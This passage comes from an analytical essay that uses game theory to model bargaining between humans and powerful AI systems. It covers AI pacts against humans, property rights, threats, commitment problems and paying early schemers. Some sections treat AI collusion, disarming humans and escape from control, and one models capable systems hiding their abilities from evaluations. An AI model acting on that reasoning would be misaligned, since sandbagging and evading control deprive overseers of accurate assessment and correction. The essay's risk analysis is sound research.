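The figures for deterring B are the same. Humans can tempt either system to cheat only by asking for less than 0.05, half of what they would get from open bidding, and even then A and B need only moderately good monitoring to deter it. The pact is in more danger if they discover cheating too late, for example after human help has already let A disable B's defences.

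Cheating also requires a human partner who believes the cheater's promise. If humans can't tell whether A will pay, they have little reason to sell, and B has little to fear. So humans might gain from tools for checking what AI systems will do. Pessimists reply that anyone who could verify a superintelligence's goals could have built one with good goals in the first place, but narrow agreements don't require verifying its goals. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out that people can inspect and test a short program even when the model that wrote it is opaque, and Tennenholtz devised his games with human programmers in mind. Humans could check a program that transferred a particular data centre to them, for example, without understanding A at all.

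The pact also has to include every system that could use human help. If humans could strengthen a third system, C, against A and B, those two would have to compete for human help again or bring C in. A and B must also expect to settle with each other, since otherwise they would have reason to offer humans something for their help. Both must also be free to make the pact. If humans could still inspect and retrain A, B would be relying on a promise that A's owners could cancel.

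## Would AI systems pay for what humans still own or supply?

In the standing example, humans have little to bargain with because A and B can obtain the whole unit without them. Suppose instead that neither system can obtain anything without chips from a factory that only humans can run, and that the factory can supply only one system. Whichever system gets the chips can obtain the whole unit. So humans can obtain 1 together with A, B, or both, but A and B without humans obtain 0.

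The core of this game contains a single division, which gives humans everything. If B held any share, A and humans would have less than 1 between them and could get more by making a deal without B. The same reasoning rules out a share for A. Bidding leads to the same result. If A offers humans 0.6, B does better by offering 0.7 than by losing the deal, and the offers rise until the winner keeps almost nothing.

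The Shapley value gives humans a smaller share, two thirds, because they add 1 whenever they join after at least one AI system, which happens in four of the six orders. When humans join first, the next system adds 1, so A and B get a sixth each.

If A and B agree to act as one buyer, only two parties remain, and neither can get anything without the other. Under Nash's rule, humans then get half, and A and B share the other half. If A and B competed, they would share a third under the Shapley value and get nothing in the core, so they have a strong reason to act together. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party anyway.

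Half of everything would still be a very good result for humans, but it depends on A and B being helpless without them. A system that could do nearly as well with its own machines would pay humans much less.

### How much an AI system needs humans

Mohseni models this dependence with a number. Humans get a share *x* of one unit of resources, and an AI system gets the rest and turns it into whatever it values. The system is fully productive only if humans get at least their upkeep, the share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity drops to a fraction θ (theta) of the full level. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. When θ is 0, the AI produces nothing without humans, as in the chip-factory example, and when θ is 1, it does just as well without them.

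Suppose the AI puts no weight on human welfare. If it leaves humans a share *x* and they keep working, it produces 1 − *x* of its maximum output. If it takes all the resources and does without humans, it produces θ of that maximum, so it will give up at most 1 − θ for human help. Humans may also be able to impose a loss on the AI if talks break down. Mohseni writes γ (gamma) for this loss, as a fraction of the AI's maximum output. The AI then expects only θ − γ from a breakdown, so it prefers any deal that leaves humans less than 1 − θ + γ.

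Mohseni compares this limit with *x*ₕ, the share that would leave humans exactly as well off as before AI. That share can be small, because AI also makes resources more productive in human hands. In the formula Mohseni uses for calculations, a tenfold rise in productivity makes *x*ₕ equal to 0.1. An AI without care can accept a share that keeps humans above their pre-AI baseline only if

*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

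Such a share exists if this condition holds and human upkeep is also below the limit. The table applies the condition with *x*ₕ = 0.1.

| AI's independence (θ) | Cost humans can impose (γ) | Limit on the human share | Can humans stay above their baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.11 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |

In the third row, the AI would produce 0.95 if humans had never existed, but would get only 0.89 if talks broke down. It will therefore accept a human share between 0.10 and 0.11, which leaves it with about 0.9. Mohseni doesn't count this arrangement as mutualism because the AI would have been better off without humans. The row also assumes that humans' threat to impose the cost is credible.

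The AI's capability doesn't appear in the condition. An AI that is a thousand times as productive gains a thousand times as much from human help, but it also gives up a thousand times as much by leaving resources to humans, so the two effects cancel out. Capability does affect γ, which is a fraction of what the AI can produce. If humans could destroy a fixed amount of output, a tenfold increase in capability would reduce γ from 0.06 to 0.006. The limit in the third row would fall to 0.056, and humans could no longer stay above their baseline.

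Humans could fare better in the model if their needs shrank faster than the AI's need for them. If resources became a hundred times as productive for humans, *x*ₕ would be 0.01, and an AI with an independence of 0.95 could easily spare them that much. But no reduction in *x*ₕ helps once θ reaches 1 and humans can impose no costs. Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability and acknowledges that the model doesn't prove this. New tasks for humans might keep appearing, as some economists argue, and then θ might never reach 1.

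### Why the price could be much lower

The limit of 1 − θ + γ is the largest human share that an AI would accept. The actual deal also depends on bargaining power, and an AI with nearly all of it would give humans just enough to keep them working. If human upkeep is 0.05 and *x*ₕ is 0.1, a share of 0.05 gives humans about 62% of their pre-AI payoff in Mohseni's formula. They would accept it if a breakdown in bargaining would leave them with less. This could happen even if the AI depended completely on humans, because humans who refused would still get only their fallback.

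Mohseni also traces a path along which an AI's capability, independence and bargaining power all rise. Humans fall below their baseline because the AI bargains harder, well before it could do without them. He chose the numbers for the path, so it isn't a forecast, but it shows that people who watched only for signs of AI independence could miss the point at which their position started to deteriorate.

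Competition between AI systems would push the price back up. In Mohseni's version, several systems bid for the help of humans, who can work with only one of them. The bids rise until winning is no better than losing, which happens when the human share reaches 1 − θ. The next table compares this result with that of a single buyer that splits the gains equally with humans. It uses the simple payoffs of the standing example, with a human fallback of 0, and assumes that upkeep is low enough to ignore.

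| AI's independence (θ) | Human share with one buyer | Human share with competing buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Competition doubles the human share in every row except the last, where that share is zero. If humans need a share of 0.1 to match their pre-AI position, competition makes a difference at 0.8 but isn't enough at 0.95. Mohseni concludes that competition determines the price of what humans supply but doesn't create demand for it.

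That conclusion seems too strong for rivals like A and B. In Mohseni's case, the losing bidder only goes without human help, so it is no worse off than if humans had never existed. When A and B are preparing for a possible war, the losing bidder also faces an enemy strengthened by that help, which is why each would pay for human support in the earlier bidding example. Rivalry can therefore create demand for human help, but only until A and B settle or merge.

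### Which humans hold the leverage

The discussion so far has treated humans as a single seller. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups of people, each group gets only its fallback, however badly the AI needs the input. The groups undercut one another, as the owners of right gloves do in Shapley's market.

Whoever controls a bottleneck, something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere, therefore has the leverage. Suppose an AI's independence is 0.8 and the missing 0.2 depends entirely on machines that only one company knows how to make. If several AI systems bid for the machines, the company's owners could get the full 0.2. Other people might do useful work, but the AI could replace any of them with someone equally good, so they would get only their fallback. The average human payoff would then be above a baseline of 0.1, even though most humans would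 get less than that.

In an example that Mohseni computes, a small elite controls the computing supply chain and stays above its baseline until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI cares about nobody. The rest of the population needs the AI's care much earlier to stay above its own baseline, assuming that the population also bargains less well and has more to lose from a conflict. Mohseni compares this with research finding that states that rely little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them.

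The result matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control could preserve some human leverage, but the people who hold it might use it only to benefit themselves. A and B could pay the owners of one chip factory well and leave everyone else as badly off as in the standing example.

### Why a stronger party might hold back

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful about an AI that puts no weight on human welfare. In his model, the AI wants to make something like paperclips, so it needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson considers four situations, each worse for humans than the last.

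In the mildest situation, a government can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The AI would most like to steal unpunished, but it would rather trade than be punished, so its choice depends on whether humans would punish it. If humans lose 4 from a theft and would lose 2 by punishing it, they will punish, so the AI buys its zinc. If they would lose 6 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft.

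In the next situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control the neighbouring territory, and humans can move some of their zinc production there. The AI can steal everything once and get little afterwards, or it can skim a moderate amount in every period. Suppose stealing yields 10 immediately and 2 in each later period, while skimming yields 6 in every period. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is at least as good if

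6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. An AI that values the next period at least half as much as this one will therefore hold back.

Humans gain from the chance to leave only if the rival would take less from them, which Thompson assumes. He also accepts that leaving would not help them if the AI systems collude. A and B could agree not to take in each other's humans, just as they could agree not to bid for human support.

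If humans have nowhere to flee, they face a monopolist. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what its subjects produce. If the ruler takes everything this year, its subjects have little reason to produce much next year. With the same figures as before, an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.5 will tax humans rather than rob them. Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they have backups and no natural lifespan. But backups wouldn't make an AI patient if it expected newer rivals to overtake it soon.

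For the worst case, in which the AI gets one chance to take what it can and has no stake in the future, Thompson adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa. Humans produce only enough zinc to live on, so the AI would gain little by robbing them, and they offer to produce more if it pays in advance. Suppose the trade is worth 5 to the AI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring humans and looking elsewhere is worth 3. The AI pays if the trade, discounted for the wait, is still worth at least 3, which requires a discount factor of at least 0.6. Humans then deliver, because otherwise the AI would seize what little they have.

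Thompson concludes that complete confiscation could happen only if humans cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere to go, and the AI is impatient.

Thompson and Mohseni disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Thompson asks whether humans avoid the worst outcome, while Mohseni asks whether they end up better off than before AI. A ruler that takes as much as it can without reducing its subjects' output leaves them roughly their upkeep, which is also what Mohseni's AI pays when it has nearly all the bargaining power. Thompson acknowledges that his reasoning applies to an AI that enslaves people, which would feed and educate its slaves if they produced more that way.

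All four situations also assume that human output stays valuable to the AI. Suppose instead that after robbing humans, the monopolist could run the mines with its own robots and get 8 per period rather than 2. Stealing then yields 10 at first and 8 in each later period, which beats a tax of 6 at any discount factor. A more patient AI has more to gain from replacing humans in this case, so patience no longer protects them.

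The same change undermines the other arrangements. An AI that can make zinc as cheaply as it can buy it gains nothing by paying in advance. A rival with no use for human workers has no reason to offer them better terms. Punishment is affected least, since it could protect people who produce nothing, but it requires humans to be strong enough to punish. The threat to stop producing never protected land or ore, which exist whether or not anyone works.

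### When human work stops covering its cost

Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote with an argument from comparative advantage. An AI might make zinc more cheaply than humans can and still prefer to leave the job to them, because it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article. They imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour and charges $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible might pay humans to maintain its servers, because it couldn't use the computing time spent on repairs to find primes.

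The argument works only if the AI is short of something that human workers don't use up. Suppose a robot needs 1 unit of energy and some chip time to maintain a server, while keeping a human alive to do the job takes 5 units of energy and no chip time. The AI hires the human if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, but uses the robot if energy is scarce. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do best to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

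They hope greater capability would remove this danger, for example if an AI short of energy built fusion reactors and was then short only of chips. But building chips takes energy, materials and land, so an AI short of chips might still compete with humans for all three, much as in the exception Noah Smith concedes.

Mohseni objects instead that although comparative advantage shows that humans add something, so θ is below 1, what they add must also be worth more than the share they need. Alice would never pay Betty more than $500. If Betty needed $600 to get by, she would still have a comparative advantage in tax returns, but it wouldn't earn her enough to live on. Mohseni mentions that the United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Horses could still pull a plough, but for most farmers their work was no longer worth what it cost to keep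 them.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs no human inputs. It would have little reason to steal, but it might harm humans by accident, for instance through pollution. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less harm, and that they would try harder to find the money if the harm were greater. But a self-sufficient AI might want nothing humans have, in which case they couldn't pay it, however desperate they were.

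### Would property rights outlast human usefulness?

Retired people no longer sell their work, but they live on what they own because others respect their property. In *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argues that humanity could retire in the same way. People choosing a country to retire to care less about the inhabitants' values than about low prices and safety from theft. If AI systems kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, Hanson thinks even a small human "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life in a vast, rich universe.

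This argument requires A and B to have a reason not to make an exception for human property, but it doesn't require human labour to be worth anything. The standing example shows one possible reason. Suppose that under a common law A owns 0.5, B owns 0.4 and humans own 0.1. If A and B seized the human share and divided it equally, each would gain 0.05. But the seizure might make each system doubt that the law still protected its own property. If war followed, A would have 0.3 instead of 0.55, and B would have 0.2 instead of 0.45. Each would therefore lose on average if the chance of war were above 20%.

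Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition that illustrates both sides of the argument. The Inquisition seized the assets of wealthy merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. People who had lent money to those merchants couldn't get it back, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Expropriating one group therefore made property less secure for others and hurt trade, but the seizures continued because the king and the nobles could do little to stop the church.

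A and B might avoid even that problem by writing a law that protects only AI systems, so that they could seize human property without either having to wonder whether it was next. The 20% figure would then be irrelevant, because a seizure that both systems expected and understood would give them little reason to fight. A commenter on *Chalmers Reply #2*, another of Hanson's posts, makes the related point that property is itself a social and political convention.

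In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replies to Hanson that if A and B can merge their goals, they have no reason to keep the peace by law, let alone by a law that also covers humans. On this view, Hanson's advice to preserve today's legal institutions into the age of AI would probably be futile. The reply is weaker if merging proves difficult, since separate systems would need some rules. But Tennenholtz's work on programs that can read each other's code shows that two systems might enforce those rules on each other without courts or any general principle of property.

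Hanson sees giving AI systems the right values as the alternative to shared law, and he doubts that anyone could do this reliably. The philosopher David Chalmers's ideal is AI systems that provably will always have benign values and will pass them on to any systems they build. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says he thinks it would be far easier and safer for each generation to pay the next to keep specific loyalties, under enforced contracts.

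One reader of Hanson's original post wondered why engineers who could make AI systems value obeying the law wouldn't give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post that responds to Hanson, adds that an AI that wanted humans to get what they want would in principle be far better for them than a trading partner. Mohseni objects that once humans have no leverage, either the enforcer must be an AI system that cares about them or the constraint must be inside the AI systems themselves. Both options depend on the values that Hanson hoped to do without.

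### Giving AI systems rights of their own

Salib and Goldstein also rely on law, but they start with the rights of AI systems. At present an AI can't make an enforceable contract, and its owner may delete it or take anything it earns. In their model, humans and a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what humans intend) therefore each do better by attacking, whatever the other does. A surprise attack on a peaceful opponent yields 5,000 and leaves the victim with 0. Mutual attack yields 1,000 each, and mutual peace yields 3,000 each.

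A treaty not to fight wouldn't help, because the winner of a war could destroy any court that might punish the breach. Salib and Goldstein propose that governments give AI systems the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then trade a vaccine for some computing time, and either side could sue over a deal of that size. If each exchange is worth 3 to each party, 1,667 of them are worth more than a successful surprise attack, so both sides would rather go on trading. Mutual attack remains an equilibrium, however, because neither side wants to stay peaceful while the other attacks.

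Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of this simple version and suggest that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. But if each exchange is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, the total has a limit. At a discount of 1% per exchange, the limit is 300. To reach 5,000, the discount must be below 0.06%. With one exchange a day, an AI would have to value an exchange a year from now at more than about 80% of one today. Gains that grew over time would make 5,000 easier to reach, and Salib and Goldstein expect trade to create a great deal of new wealth. Their proposal still depends on patience, as Thompson's tax does.

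Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that an AI might buy land or ore from humans because buying takes fewer resources than fighting, but only until it owns what it wants. After that, their proposal works only if human labour remains valuable. In the meantime, some payments would be safer for humans than others. An AI would gain nothing by taking back a vaccine formula it already knows, but it could gain by taking back a power station. Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AI systems a right to copy themselves freely, because large numbers of copies that coordinated easily could remove the incentive to trade, much as A and B did by acting as one buyer for the factory's chips.

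The most important limit Salib and Goldstein give is that systems able to reliably overpower humanity "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in attacking them. They think legal rights would make no difference in these cases, but add that even a superintelligence might not belong in this group if comparative advantage kept human work valuable. A and B in the standing example do belong in this group.

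## Could human threats or promises secure terms?

Even if A and B need nothing from humans, they might give humans a share to avoid being harmed. Suppose humans can't stop A and B from taking the whole unit, but can destroy 0.06 of it if they get no share. If A and B left humans out, they would have only 0.94 to divide, and Nash's rule would give A 0.52 and B 0.42.

Humans can't extract more than 0.06. If they demanded 0.07, A and B would have 0.93 if they agreed and 0.94 if they refused, so they would refuse and accept the damage. This assumes that A and B can divide the 0.94 however they like, which Vohra and Ray's theory doesn't allow. Below that limit, the human share depends on how many parties are bargaining.

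| Situation | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans carry out the threat | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0 |
| A, B and humans bargain as three parties | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| A and B bargain with humans as one bloc | 0.535 | 0.435 | 0.03 |
| Humans extract the maximum | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

An agreement saves 0.06. A, B and the humans split that equally, so each gains 0.02. If A and B act as one bloc, there are only two parties, so humans get half, or 0.03.

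### Why A and B could lose by joining forces

In the table, A and B each lose 0.005 by acting together, which seems backwards. Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that a person can do worse by bargaining in a group than alone, a result called the *joint-bargaining paradox*. Suppose three people can share a dollar only if all of them agree. If they bargain separately, they get a third each. If two of them bargain as one party, the outsider gets half and the other two get a quarter each.

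Chae and Heidhues's *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* extends Nash's solution to bargaining between groups. Chae and Heidhues find that forming a group doesn't benefit its members when nobody gains anything without unanimous agreement, as in sharing a dollar, but that it can benefit them in other cases. The 0.06 resembles the dollar, because A, B and humans must all agree in order to save it. They explain the paradox by saying that people who merge swap several "rights to talk" for one, which strengthens everybody outside the group.

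Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, treats the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. His earlier model gave every group the same chance, but this one makes a group's chance proportional to its membership. In his main example, three players share about 5.19, and two of them get 1.135 each if all three bargain separately. If those two merge, they get 1.125 each under the old rule and 1.167 under the new one, so the new rule removes the paradox that merging leaves them worse off. If A and B likewise kept two turns for every human turn, their bloc would get two thirds of the 0.06, and humans would be back at 0.02.

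Real bargainers may not behave as the paradox predicts. *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment* reports an experiment in which two players could bargain with a third separately or jointly. Theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one of the two stood to gain from a joint venture, but many pairs bargained jointly. This made no significant difference to their own payoffs and reduced the third player's. A and B also have a stronger reason to unite. In the earlier example of bidding for human support, a pact between them was worth 0.05 to each, ten times what they lose by uniting here.

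### Would humans carry out the threat?

If A and B ignore the threat and take everything, humans gain nothing by then destroying 0.06. People with nothing to lose might retaliate anyway, from anger or principle, but A and B could leave them 0.01 that they would lose by retaliating. Humans who cared only about their own share would then do nothing, and A and B would have given up 0.01 instead of 0.03.

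Humans could commit to a threat by setting up a mechanism that does the damage automatically unless they stop it. That makes the threat more credible, but the mechanism could go off by mistake. A 1% chance of this each year adds up to about a 40% chance within fifty years, and once the damage is done, humans have nothing left to threaten with.

A and B might also doubt that humans could do the damage. If they see a one-in-three chance that humans both can and will do it, their expected loss is 0.02, and a bloc would concede only 0.01. Humans can't remove this doubt just by declaring that they can and will act. Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by announcing which interests it would fight over, its rival learns nothing from the announcement, because the state would say whatever led the rival to take least. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia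 would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders knew Russia had reason to bluff.

To be informative, a signal must be one that a weaker or less determined party would not want to send, such as mobilising troops. Proving a threat can also weaken it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at about even if Japan attacked immediately. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because explaining how it planned to win could have made the plan less likely to work. Humans who showed A and B exactly how they could destroy 0.06 would likewise be helping them to prevent it.

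### Can humanity act as one party?

The example treats humans as one party that can make a threat and then call it off. No existing body could do this on behalf of everybody. Human groups that sell the same kind of help undercut one another, as described earlier, but threats work differently. If six groups could each destroy the same 0.06, A and B would gain nothing by paying five of them if the sixth went ahead.

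In theory, this improves the human position. If the bloc and the six groups all had to agree, Nash's rule would divide the 0.06 into seven equal parts, and the six groups would get about 0.051 between them. This is the joint-bargaining paradox again, but here it favours humans. But if each group had an independent 5% chance of refusing, there would be about a 26% chance that at least one would refuse. A and B would offer less for an agreement that might not hold, and they would offer nothing if new groups could keep making the same threat.

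### Threats as a reason to disarm humans

A and B could also try to disarm humans. Suppose the attempt would use up 0.01 and would fail one time in ten, and humans would destroy 0.06 if it failed. A and B would expect to lose 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.016, which is less than the 0.03 they would otherwise concede. The most humans could extract then falls from 0.06 to 0.016, and an even split of that gives humans 0.008.

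Powell describes a similar mechanism between states. A state may prefer to fight if the long-term cost of maintaining the forces needed to deter an attack exceeds the expected cost of trying to eliminate the danger. A and B could face the same choice if humans demanded payment every year, since one successful attempt to disarm the humans would end the payments.

The danger is greatest if whoever moves first has an advantage. Humans who expected A and B to disarm them would have a reason to carry out their threat while they still could, and A and B would have a reason to act first. A human population that posed no threat might get nothing from the bargain, but A and B would have less reason to attack it.

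A and B can make threats too. If they could credibly threaten humans with an outcome 0.06 worse than having nothing, the two threats would cancel out in Nash's theory, and the human share would fall from 0.03 to 0.

### Settlement may be likely, but on what terms?

In an April 2024 online discussion of Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett argued that AI systems would probably compromise with humans rather than go to war, because war is usually more wasteful than trade for rational, well-informed parties that can negotiate. He stressed that this doesn't depend on shared values, since simple economic models assume that strangers, firms and countries have completely different goals, yet rarely predict war by default.

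Another participant replied that nobody has settled what causes wars between humans, and described one simple way a war could start. Suppose an AI faction thinks it would win with 99% probability, and humans think they would win with 50%. If war destroys a fraction *d* of the resources, the AI faction wants at least 0.99(1 − *d*) and humans want at least 0.5(1 − *d*). These demands add up to more than 1 whenever *d* is below about 0.33, so no deal could satisfy both sides unless war would destroy at least about a third of the resources. Barnett answered that most people at any given time are not living in a war zone, even though humans are already irrational. He saw no reason why replacing one irrational party with a rational one should make war more common. The other participant thought that people judge their chances much better in wars with other humans, because they have a long record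 to learn from.

If Barnett is right and the parties settle, the deal only has to be better for the AI systems than fighting. Humans can therefore get at most what is left after the AI systems get as much as they would expect from war. If the AI side would win with probability 0.99 and war would destroy 6% of the resources, it would expect 0.99 × 0.94 ≈ 0.931 from war, and humans would expect 0.01 × 0.94 ≈ 0.009. Both sides would prefer any deal that gives humans between 0.009 and 0.069 of the resources to war, and bargaining power would determine the share within that range. So humans could lose more than nine tenths of what they now hold without a war.

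Barnett has suggested that even a very small share could leave humans well off. This is plausible if the unit is a galaxy's resources, but less so if it is Earth's. Housing everyone at Bangladesh's population density would take up roughly a twentieth of the world's land. An AI system that wanted to expand into space might also value Earth's resources most, since it would use them first and any early delay would reduce what it could eventually reach. And the 0.06 would become a smaller share of the total as the AI systems' output grew, as in Mohseni's model.

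### A party growing stronger cannot promise today's terms

The same forum critic asked how humans would know that an AI faction wouldn't dispossess them later, when it was even more powerful. He compared humans in that position to landlords after a communist takeover, a class that consumed much more than it produced.

Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer some deal to war but can't trust each other to keep it. Suppose humans and an AI system divide one unit of resources in each of two periods. A war in either period would destroy a fifth of the resources from then on, and the winner would keep the rest. If humans have a 70% chance of winning now, war is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to them. By the second period, their chance will have fallen to 10%, and the AI will need to leave them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to avoid a war. Even if the AI gave humans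 the entire unit in the first period, they would get only 1.08 in total, so they would do better to fight now. The AI would expect only 0.48 from that war. Both sides would prefer a binding deal that gave humans 1.2 and the AI 0.8 over the two periods, but the AI would have to give humans at least 0.2 in the second period, and it can't bind itself to do that.

If humans' chance of winning fell only to 50%, they could expect 0.4 in the second period, and a first-period offer of 0.72 would prevent war. Powell concludes that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to fail. He finds the same mechanism behind wars to stop a rival from rising, surprise attacks where striking first is an advantage, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967.

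The exchange between Barnett and Dai on such questions partly inspired Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the theory to AI. Goldstein expects unusually large shifts in power because AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may help improve their own successors. Some of the most obvious bargains would themselves shift power. An AI system that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, as would humans who allowed the system to improve itself. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited amount would shift power to some extent. He suggests capping increases in capability.

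Goldstein confines his argument to AI systems of roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger systems to people stepping on ant-hills, because conflict would cost them almost nothing. A and B are probably closer to that case, so the commitment problem matters most before they become that strong.

Mohseni models that period. After a first agreement, humans can either halt the development of more capable AI, which keeps the existing terms in place, or let it continue and bargain again with a stronger AI. Suppose the first agreement gives humans 0.3 and the AI 0.7, and continuing would raise the total from 1 to 10. If the stronger AI would leave humans only 0.1, humans do better to halt and keep their 0.3. Both sides then miss out on a division such as 0.5 for humans and 9.5 for the AI. Mohseni proves that if the AI could commit to a later share at the start, humans would halt only when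 no later division could make one side better off without making the other worse off.

Such a commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outwit its enforcers. The terms would also depend on how much power each side had when they agreed, so Mohseni advises building commitment devices while humans can still halt development. If humans could shut down both A and B, the two acting as a bloc would have to concede half of the unit, as in the chip-factory example. Once humans could do only 0.06 of damage, the bloc would have to concede only 0.03. But a promise of half would be worth little if A and B could ignore it later, so humans might prefer a smaller share they could protect.

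Humans also need to know when to halt, but a rule to halt only when tests show high capability would give capable systems a reason to fail the tests. Mohseni considers AI systems that know humans would stop a highly capable system, and assumes that highly capable systems are not too common. A capable system will then hide its abilities if the loss from hiding them is less than (1 − η)*V*, where *V* is the value of continuing and η (eta) is the chance that an evaluation exposes the concealment. If continuing is worth 10 and the chance of exposure is 30%, the system will hide its abilities whenever the loss is below 7. Even a well-meaning system that values continuing would do this, so concealment in this model is not evidence of bad intentions.

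### Paying AI systems early

Humans could also make promises. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) concerns AI systems that hide goals conflicting with those of humans but are not yet strong enough to take over. Such a system might accept a modest, safe reward for revealing its goals or helping humans control other systems, because its alternative is a gamble.

Suppose A is still under human control and has a 10% chance of escaping and reaching its 0.55 settlement with B. If failure would leave it with nothing, trying to escape is worth 0.055 to A, so a guaranteed 0.06 is better. If its chance of escaping rose to 50%, humans would have to offer more than 0.275. By lowering the chance of escape, better security makes humans safer and reduces the share they must offer. Humans could also offer less if A values extra resources less the more it has. If its payoff is the square root of its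 share, a guaranteed 0.0055 is worth as much to it as the 10% chance of 0.55.

Human promises, unlike the later promises of a stronger AI, come from the party that currently holds nearly everything, so humans have the means to keep them. The difficulty is convincing A that they will. A developer could use a confession as a reason to retrain or delete the system that made it. A might also suspect that the offer was a test, since developers do test their systems with invented situations. A public record of never making fake offers would help, as would an independent trust that held the promised resources for A. Even then, a company can't promise resources that belong to the rest of the world, and human institutions have often broken promises when the stakes were high.

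Paying also creates bad incentives. If confessing to conflicting goals earns a reward, a system might claim goals it doesn't have, or threaten harm to have something to sell. The next system might ask for the same payment. And it isn't obvious whom to pay when one model can take on many personalities with different aims. These problems seem more manageable for small deals, such as payment for reporting one's own faults, than for a deal over how to divide the world.

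### Rewards from other possible worlds

A more speculative proposal is that humans could bargain for their lives with resources they hold in other possible worlds. David Matolcsi has defended a version of this idea, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued against it.

In some possible worlds, humans keep control of powerful AI and end up with vast resources. They could spend a small share of those resources on the goals of AI systems that spare humans in other worlds. They would never meet those systems, but they could simulate systems like A in situations where a takeover seemed possible, and promote the goals of the ones that left humans alive. If A expected this, it would have a selfish reason to spare humans, provided that it cared about its goals in every world or couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation. The arrangement resembles Treutlein's bargains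 between agents that can never communicate.

Suppose A gives 10% of its weight to worlds where humans won and 90% to worlds where A won. Sparing humans is then worthwhile for A if the reward is more than nine times what it gives up. If A gives up the sunlight that reaches Earth, which Yudkowsky calculated as 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output, a reward of about 4 parts in a billion is enough. Yudkowsky's objection that a request being small is no reason to grant it would no longer apply, because A would get something in return.

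Humans who won would no longer need to keep their promise. The promise affects A only if A can predict that they will keep it, and people have not yet shown that they would. Humans may also win in very few worlds, and they might have to reward a huge variety of AI systems with different goals, which would leave little for each. Powerful parties in other worlds could offer A more to use the sunlight for something else. And an AI system that cared only about its own world, and was sure it wasn't in a simulation, would have no reason to accept any of these offers.

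## What would humans get if one of the AI systems cared about them?

An AI system that cared about humans could leave them something without being threatened or paid. Caring here means that the system's own payoff puts a positive weight on human welfare. After A and B settle, A holds 0.55 and could easily give humans a little. Whether it would give them anything depends more on the form its care takes than on whether it cares.

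Suppose A values a unit of resources given to humans 1% as much as a unit it keeps. A then gives humans nothing, because it would lose 1 and gain only 0.01 for each unit it handed over. The result is the same at 50% or 99%. Above 100%, A would give humans everything it held.

Now suppose A's care is worth 0.01 times the natural logarithm of the human share. A logarithm rises very steeply when the share is tiny and flattens out as the share grows, so the first crumbs matter a great deal to A and later ones hardly at all. If A gives humans *x*, its payoff is

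(0.55 − *x*) + 0.01 × ln *x*.

Each extra unit A gives humans uses up 1 unit of A's payoff and adds 0.01/*x* to it, where *x* is the amount humans receive. The loss and gain are equal when *x* is 0.01, so A gives humans 0.01. The table compares several forms of care that use the same small number.

| What A's care is worth to it | What A gives humans |
|---|---|
| 0.01 × the human share | 0 |
| 0.01 × the square root of the human share | 0.000025 |
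| 0.01 × the logarithm of the human share | 0.01 |
| 0.01 if humans have at least 0.001, otherwise nothing | 0.001 |

If A also valued its own resources logarithmically, with a weight of 0.99 on its own share and 0.01 on the human share, it would give humans 1% of whatever it held, or 0.0055 here. Such a system is like a household that spreads its income over many purposes, whereas A with the care in the first row is more like an investor who puts everything into the asset with the highest return.

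### Would a trace of kindness be enough?

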